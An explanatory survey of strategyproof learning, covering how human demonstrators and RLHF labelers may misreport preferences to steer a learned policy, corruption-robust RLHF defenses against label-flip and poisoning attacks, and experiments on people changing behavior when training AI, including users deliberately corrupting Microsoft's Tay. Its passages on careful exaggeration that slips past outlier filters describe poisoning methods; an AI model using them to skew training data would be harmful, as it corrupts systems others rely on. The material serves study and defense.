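# Strategyproof Learning from Demonstrators and Labelers Who May Misreport

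## Learning a policy from people who have a stake in it

Many AI systems learn how to behave by imitating people or by training on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. If those people will later be affected by the system, they have an incentive to distort what they demonstrate or report. Strategyproof learning is the study of training procedures that remove or weaken this incentive. It combines machine learning with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision.

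A delivery robot might learn how far to stay from pedestrians by averaging the distances that three people keep when they demonstrate by steering it along a pavement. Their ideal distances are 1, 2 and 6 metres. If all three steer the way they want the robot to drive, it learns to keep 3 metres. The third person thinks that is too close. If she keeps 15 metres away instead, the average becomes (1 + 2 + 15)/3 = 6 metres, which is the distance she wanted.

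With n demonstrators, a person who wants the average to land on t has to show n × t minus the sum of what the others show, which here is 3 × 6 − 3 = 15. Hitting the target exactly takes a good guess about the others. Knowing which way to push takes much less. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe the same move on an expert panel: a member who thinks the others' estimates are too low reports a number above her real one, and the average follows her. The first demonstrator has less room for this. To bring the robot back to 1 metre against a report of 15 he would need to show −14, and since he cannot go below zero, the best he can do is drag the average down to about 5.7. Once everybody exaggerates, the result depends heavily on who has space to exaggerate in. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), a paper on aggregating community standards, argues against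 averaging wherever the parties care about the outcome and can misrepresent their views. (Taking the middle report instead of the mean would remove the temptation, for reasons that come later.)

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Demonstrators* steer the robot, and *labelers* compare or rate outputs. A *report* is whatever a demonstrator or labeler gives the learner, and *strategic misreporting* means giving an untruthful report to get a policy one likes better. The *learning rule*, which economists call a mechanism, is the procedure that turns everyone's reports into one policy, in this case averaging. A learning rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

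### From demonstrations to a reward

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning from demonstrations. Behavior cloning trains a policy directly to do what the demonstrator did in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each state) that explains the demonstrator's behavior, then computes a policy that earns a high score. In the book's example, a robot should cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may copy a right turn at one intersection and fail at another that the demonstrator never visited. If the robot instead infers a reward for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that were not in the demonstrations.

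Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features:

$$R(x,u) = w^\top \phi(x,u)$$

Here φ(x,u) lists measurable features of taking action u in state x, and the *reward parameter* w lists the weight a person places on each one. The designer picks the features, but the weights are private, so the learner can estimate them only from reports.

Linearity is a milder restriction than it looks because the designer can add features, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In the robot example, suppose a person with ideal distance t penalises deviations by their square, so a distance d scores −(d − t)². Expanding this and dropping the constant gives 2t × d − d², which is linear in the two features d and d², with weights 2t and −1. The three demonstrators then have reward parameters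 (2, −1), (4, −1) and (12, −1). Their average is (6, −1), and the distance that scores best under it is 3 metres. For people with these preferences, averaging the reward parameters gives the same result as averaging the ideal distances.

A policy's value to a person is the total reward it can expect to collect over time, usually with later rewards discounted. When the reward is linear, this value splits neatly in two. Write μ(π) for the *feature expectation* of policy π, meaning the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. The value is then w · μ(π). If the demonstrator's own policy π* is the best one by her lights, her weights must satisfy

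$$w^\top \mu(\pi^*) \ge w^\top \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

and inverse reinforcement learning searches for weights that do. Unfortunately many do. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the inequality and says nothing about anyone's preferences; doubling all the weights changes nothing either. Practical methods add a tie-breaker, for instance by preferring weights under which the demonstration beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

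Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way around the ambiguity in 2004, and Gammelli and colleagues describe their method. The learner only needs a policy whose feature expectation is within some small ε of the demonstrator's, so it doesn't have to find the true weights. If the true weight vector w has length at most 1, the difference in value between the two policies, |w · (μ(π) − μ(π*))|, is at most the length of w times the length of the gap in feature expectations, and so at most ε. The robot therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator by her own standard, even if the weights it settled on are wrong.

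That argument holds only if the demonstrator behaves as she really prefers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes suboptimal, and shaped by factors that the features leave out. The person who steers 15 metres wide on purpose poses a different problem. Her path can be perfectly steady, and the reward parameter (30, −1) explains it perfectly even though it doesn't reflect her real preferences.

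Norms fit the same framework. "Deliver quickly" is a goal and "do not pass within two metres of a person" is a constraint, but the learner can infer either from what people do and avoid doing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is an example of inferring constraints. Someone who wants the robot to follow a stricter norm has the same reason to act more strictly than she otherwise would.

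### From comparisons to a policy

For many tasks nobody can demonstrate the ideal behavior or write down a formula for it, yet people can say which of two attempts is better. Learning from comparisons needs a model that connects these choices to an underlying reward, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Let r(x,y) be the reward a person attaches to response y in situation x. The probability that she picks y over y′ is

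$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If the difference is 0, a person picks each response half the time. She picks the better one about 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. The formula also lets us infer rewards from choices. If somebody picks y 95% of the time, the model implies that she values it about 3 units more than the alternative. The model therefore uses how consistently a person chooses to measure how strongly she feels, but she can easily fake that consistency.

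Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds a full training procedure on this model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version for language models. Training starts from a base policy, typically a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples. Labelers see a prompt with two candidate responses and choose one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores any response to any prompt, by minimizing

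$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

over all the recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the labeler chose and y⁻ the one she rejected. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. Finally the developers train the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term penalizes drift from the base policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The parameter β sets how strongly training favors reward.

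That last setting matters for anyone trying to influence the result. With no other limits on the policy, the best solution multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(β × r). If one response scores 0.5 higher than another, training shifts their odds by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 2 and about 148 at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow in this way during policy training. The same must be true of a small deliberate distortion.

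Halpern and colleagues also expect the reward model to learn implicit norms, since labelers can repeatedly reject rude or reckless answers without stating the rule they are applying.

### When there are several teachers

A person who is the only teacher of a robot that is trying to serve her has little reason to mislead it. When several people with different wishes teach the robot, it has to combine their preferences as well as infer them, and each teacher has a reason to misreport hers to sway the result. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the first paper to pose this problem for a robot that learns from many people's demonstrations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the first to study it for RLHF without payments, where the comparisons are collected before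 training begins. Earlier proposals paid labelers for honesty or reweighted them during an online process.

One of the designs that Fickinger and colleagues consider separates learning people's rewards from combining them. The robot runs inverse reinforcement learning on each person's demonstrations separately, combines the resulting rewards with a formula, and trains a policy on the output. The formula might add the rewards up, or it might take the lowest one, so that the robot looks after whoever is worst off. Someone has to choose the formula, because data about individual preferences can't determine which one to use.

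In ordinary RLHF, developers commonly pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them, which implicitly treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a shared opinion. Suppose three labelers compare responses A and B many times. Two pick A 74% of the time, and the third picks it 2% of the time. A wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model free to score each response separately will rate the two equally. But the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to each labeler separately, gives A an advantage of about 1.05 for each of the first two and a disadvantage of about 3.9 for the third. On average, the labelers are better off with B by about 0.6. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, pooled win rates cannot reliably identify the response that benefits people most unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the reward difference.

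Fitting each labeler separately and then averaging would find B, but it would also let each labeler shift the result by exaggerating. If the third labeler picks B 99.9% of the time instead of 98%, her apparent dislike of A grows from 3.9 to 6.9, and the average moves with it. A rule that takes into account how strongly people feel gives them a reason to overstate their preferences, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that incentive.

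### Measuring what a policy is worth to everyone

To say how much damage a misreport does, one needs a yardstick. *Social welfare* is the average, over all participants, of how good the policy is for each of them by their true preferences. In the notation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, with k labelers and J_i(π) for the total reward that labeler i can expect from policy π,

$$\mathcal{W}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi)$$

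This average is defined on true values, but a learner can compute it only from reports, so a false report makes the learner maximize the wrong quantity.

The *approximation ratio* of a learning rule is the welfare it achieves divided by the best achievable welfare, W(π)/W(π*), in the worst case over all the preferences people might have. Here π* is now the policy that maximizes social welfare. The ratio is at most 1, and higher is better. When the goal is to minimize a cost, the ratio is the rule's cost divided by the lowest achievable cost. A perfect rule still has a ratio of 1, but worse rules have higher ratios.

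Each person's loss can be measured as the squared difference between the distance the robot keeps and the distance that person wants. If all three report honestly, the robot keeps 3 metres and their losses are 4, 1 and 9. The total of 14 is the lowest any distance can achieve. After the third person's misreport, the robot keeps 6 metres, the losses are 25, 16 and 0, and the total rises to 41, about 2.9 times the minimum. This is close to the most harm one liar can do. If one of n demonstrators pulls the average all the way to her own ideal while the others report honestly, the total can reach n times the minimum, or 3 times here. It reaches that limit when all the others want the same distance.

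Judging a policy by people's average reward relies on two assumptions. The first is that one person's units are comparable with another's, since someone whose weights are all ten times larger counts ten times as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues cap the length of every reward parameter, while Fickinger and colleagues, in a simpler model where people choose among a fixed set of actions, require each person's rewards to sum to 1. Both are conventions, and a different one could rank the same policies differently. The second assumption is that the people who took part represent everyone the system should serve, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assume of their labelers. The preferences of a pedestrian who never steered the robot count only if one of the three demonstrators happens to share them.

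## What counts as strategic misreporting

The demonstrator who keeps 15 metres to raise an average to 6 is clearly misreporting. A tired labeler and a labeler who follows instructions she dislikes also give answers that don't match their preferences, but neither is trying to steer the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate these cases with a definition that compares what a person gets from the learned policy when she reports truthfully with what she gets when she doesn't.

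### The formal definition

Labeler i has a true reward parameter θᵢ*, and the developers give her a fixed set of comparisons. If she is truthful, her answers are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model with parameter θᵢ*, and they form a dataset Dᵢ*. If she misreports, she picks another parameter θ̃ᵢ and answers as if it were her true one, which produces a dataset D̃ᵢ. The learning rule turns everyone's data into a policy π̂. Her utility is Jᵢ(π̂), measured with her true parameter whether or not she misreports.

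The learning rule is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every false parameter θ̃ᵢ and every possible dataset D₋ᵢ from the other labelers,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\right]$$

The expectations average over the randomness in her own answers, so she can still be unlucky and wish afterwards that she had answered differently. Since the others' data D₋ᵢ can be anything, including lies, she doesn't need to guess whether they are honest.

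A rule is *ε-strategyproof*, or approximately strategyproof, if a misreport never raises her expected utility by more than ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\right] - \varepsilon$$

In the robot example, the third demonstrator's lie cut her loss from 9 to 0. Averaging therefore fails the test for any ε below 9. If distances have no upper limit, it fails for every ε, because her gain is the squared distance between her ideal and the honest average.

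*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a research program in which designers train auction rules as neural networks and measure this gain directly. A person's *regret* is the most she could gain by misreporting, and the designers estimate it by using a computer to search for profitable lies. The search can miss the most profitable lie, so an ε estimated this way may be too low, whereas a proven ε holds against every lie the model allows.

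*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses another relaxation. It equates a group's utility with the probability that the policy gives the group's favorite response, and limits what groups can gain from misreporting in equilibrium, when all of them are acting strategically. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds whatever the other groups do. These definitions don't predict how people will behave, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that laboratory subjects sometimes misreport even when the rule is strategyproof.

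### Why labelers choose a pattern and not single answers

In this model a labeler chooses in advance how she will tend to answer, and she can't flip individual answers after drawing them. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude flipping because it would make manipulation hard to distinguish from the correction of noise. Suppose a labeler values one response 1 unit more than another and compares the two 100 times. Her truthful answers favor the response she prefers about 73 times. If she then corrects the other 27, all 100 answers favor it, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them gives a preference of unlimited strength. Even if she only meant to fix mistakes, her corrections remove the evidence that her preference is mild.

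Because of this restriction, the guarantee covers only lies that look like the honest answers of some person with a linear reward. A labeler who is truthful on 95 prompts and lies on the five she cares about may produce data that fit no such person, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

Wojtowicz and colleagues skip the sampling step and let people report their parameters directly. They also show that much depends on whether a report can express how strong a preference is. Ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if honest labelers always pick the response they prefer, the deployed model faces the same mix of questions as in training, and it chooses between responses with the fitted probabilities. On each question, a labeler can only push the share of votes toward one side, and her honest answer already pushes it toward the side she prefers.

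### Error, disagreement, private gain, teaching and sabotage

For demonstrators the definition needs one more term, because steering a robot can be worth something in itself. Fickinger and colleagues study a setting in which people first work for their own benefit while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for everyone. If gᵢ(d) is what person i earns during her demonstration d, her total utility is

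$$U_i = g_i(d) + J_i(\hat\pi(d, d_{-i}))$$

When a courier paid per parcel cuts through a crowd while the robot watches, she breaks a norm to raise her private gain gᵢ. The robot may learn the wrong lesson from this, but she would do the same with no robot there. A better learning rule therefore wouldn't stop her, although fines might. A strategic demonstrator instead gives up some of gᵢ to improve the policy she will live with later.

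Random error and sincere disagreement don't depend on whether a learner will use the data. A tired labeler makes slips whether or not anyone trains on her answers. Someone who wants 15 metres of clearance keeps 15 metres either way, and her path is identical to that of someone who wants 6 but shows 15. No statistical test of the demonstrations alone can distinguish these two people, because they differ only in the clearance they truly want, which nobody else can observe. This is a good reason to remove the incentive to misreport instead of trying to detect misreporting.

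Teaching is harder to separate from strategy, because a teacher does change her behavior for the learner's sake. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models how a person should act if she wants an observer to infer her goal. In two experiments, people who were teaching a task departed from ordinary performance in the ways the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task, learned better from the teaching than from ordinary performance. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry meaning only when actor and observer both understand that the actor is trying to convey something. A teacher who swings wide around a pedestrian to make it obvious that she keeps her distance may therefore mislead a robot that copies that distance literally. But she wants the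 robot to learn her true reward parameter, while a strategic misreporter's plan depends on the robot getting it wrong.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) gives an example of sabotage, in which annotators label hate speech as desirable to ruin a content moderation system. The strategic model can include such a saboteur if her true parameter rewards harmful outputs. But a strategyproof rule then guarantees only that she cannot do better by lying than by openly asking for harm. It does not limit how much the other participants lose.

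### Corruption-robust RLHF

A separate line of work protects the policy from bad data without asking why the data are bad. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects the finished dataset of N comparisons and rewrites up to a share η of them, changing labels, recorded actions or both. Their learner fits the reward parameter to the most consistent part of the data:

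$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\eta)N} \; \sum_{j \in S} \log P_\theta(o_j)$$

Here o_j is the answer to comparison j. In practice the algorithm fits a reward, keeps the 1 − η share of comparisons that this reward explains best, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The learner then trains a policy with a method that tolerates corrupted data.

The gap between this policy and the best one depends on η and on how well the data cover the available behavior. With thorough coverage, the gap is almost proportional to η. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, it grows with √η or with the fourth root of η. If 1% of the data are corrupt, η is 0.01, its square root is 0.1 and its fourth root is about 0.32. These values are then multiplied by factors for the length of the task and the number of features.

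Bukharin and colleagues keep all the data and give each comparison its own error term. Their method, R³M, assumes that a labeler picks y over y′ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y') + \delta_j)}}$$

where δ_j is zero for a clean label. The learner fits the reward and the error terms together and charges a penalty of λ|δ_j| for each term it uses. In ordinary RLHF the pull of a single label on the reward difference approaches 1 as the label becomes more surprising. With R³M's update formula it stops at λ, because the error term absorbs the rest. The errors may be deliberate, as long as they are rare and limited in size. With s bad labels among n, and m combinations of situation and response, the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times (s + m)/n. Bad labels therefore cost little while s is no larger than m.

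In that bound, s/n stays at a tenth if one labeler in ten slants all her answers, however much data the developers collect. Bukharin and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery of the true reward only when the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. They tested R³M on simulated robots with labels from simulated careless, shortsighted and irrational annotators. It beat standard RLHF in every case, but none of these annotators was designed to misreport in order to get a policy it preferred.

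Both methods can also discard the labels of an honest minority, because they assume one true reward behind all the labels. Suppose 80 labels favor response A, 20 favor response B, and all of them are sincere. A learner designed to handle corruption in up to a fifth of the labels gets its best fit by dropping all 20 labels for B.

Meanwhile, a filter may miss a labeler who exaggerates carefully. The labeler from the earlier example who picks B 99.9% of the time instead of 98% changes about 19 answers in 1,000. Each change makes her data more consistent, so the changed answers don't stand out to a filter that looks for surprising answers within her data. Yet when rewards are fitted separately and then averaged, those changes shift the average reward difference by one unit.

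Strategyproofness handles labelers who would lie if they could profit, however many there are, but it gives no comparable protection against careless ones. A system with both strategic and careless labelers needs a guarantee for each, and neither guarantee follows from the other.

Most follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 extends the corruption model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into those that assume a particular model of noise, which may be unrealistic, and those that optimize for the worst case among many possible data distributions. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) introduces a way to detect mislabeled comparisons and reports many in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Removing them improved training across several methods, but this doesn't show whether they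 were mistakes, lies or minority opinions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantees to systems with several interacting agents.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study training in which labels keep arriving and an adversary may flip C of them over K rounds. Their bound on the total loss has a term for clean data that grows with √K and a separate penalty proportional to C. The penalty per round approaches zero only if flips become rarer over time, a limitation R³M shares.

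*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) comes closest to the strategic model, because its attacker flips labels to steer training toward a target policy. The paper defends direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the paper, earlier work on already collected data lacked defenses against such targeted attacks. The defense still relies on a limit on how many labels the attacker can flip, and it doesn't make honest labeling the attacker's best choice.

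### Questions that fix a threat model

A guarantee means little until one knows whom it is meant to stop. The three main models differ on almost every point.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Mandal and colleagues | Bukharin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person want? | The policy with the highest reward for her | No assumption | No assumption |
| What does she know? | Possibly everyone else's data | The whole dataset | No assumption |
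| What can she alter? | The pattern of her own labels | Labels and recorded actions, up to a fixed share | The odds of a limited number of labels |
| Does she act alone? | Yes, though others may also lie | Irrelevant, only the share counts | Irrelevant, only the number counts |
| Does she choose the situations? | No | She can rewrite them | No |

Labelers' motives vary more than the table suggests, and only some labelers are trying to maximize an objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists labelers who are inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated, or selected by how a platform hands out contracts.

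*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds that labelers' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their answers, and recommends showing them how the agent really behaves before they judge it. Repeating this during training may also show them how their answers influence the policy. That would help honest labelers give useful answers, but it would also make it easier for strategic labelers to choose misreports that steer the policy toward what they want.

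The choice of situations matters most for demonstrators, who often decide where to drive. Someone who drives only through empty streets doesn't show how much room she would give a pedestrian. Her driving is truthful, so a definition based on false parameters doesn't count this as misreporting, even if she chose the route to keep the robot from learning this. The inequality also covers only one participant deviating alone, so coordinated groups and people with several accounts require stronger conditions.

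### Hard cases

A labeler or demonstrator may exaggerate her view to offset others whom she considers biased. Suppose the third demonstrator shows 9 metres instead of 6. The second, who wants 2, responds by showing 0, and the robot keeps 3.3 metres instead of 4. This is strategic misreporting, even if she thinks of it as restoring fairness, because she used a false report to get a policy closer to her own ideal. Under a strategyproof rule she would gain nothing from it, even when others are lying.

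Now suppose the first demonstrator exaggerates instead, by showing 0 metres, and the second shows 3 to bring the average back to the 3 metres that honest demonstrations would have given. If the second had shown the 2 metres she wants, the average would have been 2.7, so correcting the exaggeration moved the result further from her ideal. If she values a fair outcome, the formal model can't represent that, because each person's reward parameter doesn't depend on what the others want.

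A labeler who follows guidelines she rejects isn't trying to get a policy she prefers, so she isn't misreporting strategically. Whether her labels are truthful depends on the question she was asked. If her job is to apply the guidelines, a colleague who quietly lets his own opinions influence his labels is the one misreporting strategically. The labels then describe the preferences of whoever wrote the guidelines, so welfare computed from them is not the labelers' welfare.

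A demonstrator who drives more carefully than usual because a machine is learning from her can be truthful. Her reward parameter describes how she wants the robot to behave, and she may want it to be more careful than she manages to be herself. She may also want everyone else's robot to follow a norm that she finds inconvenient. If she is only trying to impress observers, her extra care falls under private gain. She is misreporting strategically if she shows more care than she wants from the robot to outweigh people who want less.

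All of these judgments assume that a true parameter exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. They add that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI systems. For such a labeler, the left side of the strategyproofness inequality has no definite value, because there is no truthful report to compare with the one she gave.

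## Evidence that people misreport to steer a learner

Experimenters can't observe a person's true reward parameter, so they test for misreporting indirectly. They tell some participants that a machine is learning from them and compare their behavior with that of participants who aren't told. A difference shows that people change their behavior for a learner, but not that they do so for their own benefit or well enough to change the policy the machine learns. The evidence that people change their behavior is good. The evidence on motive is mixed, and very little of it concerns a learned policy that actually changed.

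### Behaving differently for a machine

The most direct experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. People tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

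Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people online to accept or reject offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Each person played 24 rounds, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group, and about as many of the fair ones. The gap on unfair offers was modest, at about 0.36 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistics.

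A second experiment, with 339 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other participants would meet. Both training groups rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group, this time by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also rejected somewhat more of the fair offers, probably because they were less willing to accept $4.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers also invited people back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier still played as if they were training one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit,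 though some participants may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, a developer can't recover people's ordinary behavior just by telling them that training is over.

People also adapt to recommendation algorithms. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, start from a model of a listener who responds to song Z with behavior B, such as listening to the end or clicking "like", and gets a benefit U(B,Z) from it. A naive listener picks whatever is best for her during the current song. A strategic listener maximizes her expected total over T songs,

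$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

and takes into account that her behavior now affects which songs she hears later. She might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want twenty more like it. The model gives two ways to tell these listeners apart. Only the strategic one should care how the algorithm learns, and only she should behave differently when recommendations are still to come.

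Cen and colleagues tested both predictions on a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. After a five-minute warm-up, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no hint. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain differences in behavior.

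In the next five minutes, participants with the hint about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those with the hint about listening time rated 6.4. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than people who didn't. They also made 3 more quick skips and about 7 more clicks on the player's other controls, and they spent nearly a fifth less time on each song.

Participants in such experiments sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, but that can't easily explain all of these results. The instructions never mentioned the other controls. The hint about listening time didn't mention ratings either, yet people who received it gave 3 fewer ratings than people with no hint.

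Under the strategic model, listeners whose recommendations are at stake should respond more strongly to a hint about how the algorithm works than listeners with nothing at stake. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people arrived believing that explicit feedback matters most, and gave more of it regardless of the hint. Another possible explanation is that some people follow a hint even when they have nothing to gain.

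### Self-interest and other motives

Very little money was at stake in the ultimatum games. In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues paid participants 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. If all six offers came up equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. They paid 15% in the later session, so a selfish participant who expected to face the AI again had a reason to make it more generous.

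Yet people who trained the AI for strangers rejected unfair offers at about the same rate as people who would face it themselves. A comparison of 234 people could miss a small difference, but the difference should have been large if self-interest were the main motive. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. They also note that people might be less willing to pay for fairness when larger sums are at stake.

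Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the game so that a selfish participant and a fair-minded one would make opposite choices. This time the AI learned to respond to proposals, and some participants knew that it would later respond to their own. A selfish participant should have accepted every offer, because that earned her money at once and taught the AI to accept low offers from her later. In a $10 split, she could keep $9 if the AI would accept $1, but only $6 if it would accept no less than $4. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. In the university's announcement of the earlier study, Kool had already suggested that participants might not be thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment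 might simply bring out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Whether these people are misreporting depends on what the AI is learning. If it is learning which offers people will accept, a participant who rejects $3 only because the AI is learning from her gives a false report, since she would normally take the money. Her misreport can be strategic even if she will never meet the AI, as long as she cares how it treats people. But if the AI is learning how to respond to offers, her rejection may be a truthful demonstration of how she wants it to behave, just as a driver who wants the robot to be more careful than she is may take extra care when demonstrating.

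Listeners in the music experiment had a more clearly personal motive, because the recommendations were for them. People who used music services often, and so presumably had more to gain from good recommendations, added 4.7 ratings when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users. Age did not consistently affect how strongly people responded, although the researchers had expected younger participants to be more strategic.

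The experiment doesn't show that the extra feedback was false, however, because nobody knows which songs the listeners enjoyed. A listener who clicked "like" more often may have been marking more of the songs she enjoyed, which would teach the algorithm her real taste. The survey that followed gives better evidence of distortion. Nearly half the participants said that they strategize on the platforms they normally use. Some said that they ignore things they like so that the platform won't show them too much of the same, and others keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in private mode. These are self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than a measured change in behavior. The listeners also weren't competing with one another. A person who hides her taste for sentimental ballads is trying to correct what she sees as a crude algorithm, and nobody else has to listen to the result.

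An experiment closer to the delivery robot would put people with different wishes under one shared policy and vary the learning rule. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and colleagues that compared two learning rules. Participants misreported more under ordinary least squares, which fits a line by minimizing the squared errors, than under a strategyproof method called a resistant line estimator. The robot's averaging rule is the simplest case of least squares, where the "line" is a single number.

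That comparison is better evidence about motive than the ultimatum games are. People who distort their reports out of habit, or because they enjoy making a point, should do so under either rule. If people distort more when they gain from it, at least some of them are responding to the incentive. Huang and colleagues give the direction of the difference but not its size, and some people may still have misreported under the strategyproof rule, as happens with strategyproof matching rules.

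Huang and colleagues mention an example from outside the laboratory, the clothing chain Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. Managers frequently inflated their requests when popular items were scarce. Their self-interest is clear, since each wanted more of a limited supply for her own store. But a shipment request is also an order for stock, so managers would have a reason to exaggerate even if head office filled orders by hand.

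### Whether the policy moves

Most of these studies end before the learner has learned anything. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues told participants that their choices would train an AI, but their paper doesn't report the results of the later session. Participants weren't told how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what effect rejecting an offer would have. An AI that tried to maximize its own earnings might respond to rejections by offering more. The researchers also mention an AI that tries to minimize the participant's earnings, which could learn to make exactly the offers the participant rejects.

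In the music experiment, Cen and colleagues chose the songs at random so that nobody's clicks could affect what came next. This avoided a problem on real platforms, where a person's behavior changes her recommendations, which then change her behavior, making it hard to tell which caused which. The results show that people try to steer their recommendations, but they don't show how well people succeed, because the listeners' clicks had no effect on the songs they heard during the experiment.

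Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest case of a system that users changed. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to shut the account down within 16 hours. The offensive tweets leave little doubt that a determined crowd can change a system that learns from the public. How much any one user changed Tay is unknown, because no second Tay learned from the same conversations without that user. The users' motive also looks more like sabotage or amusement than a wish for a chatbot they would like to use. At Zara, by contrast, the self-interest was obvious and the inflated requests went into the forecasts, but Huang and colleagues don't report how much the forecasts or shipments changed.

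None of these studies or cases involves annotators paid by a developer to compare outputs for RLHF. The closest are the participants in the ultimatum and music experiments, many of whom were workers from online research platforms. The 2023 ultimatum experiments paid a median of about $10 an hour for six minutes of work.

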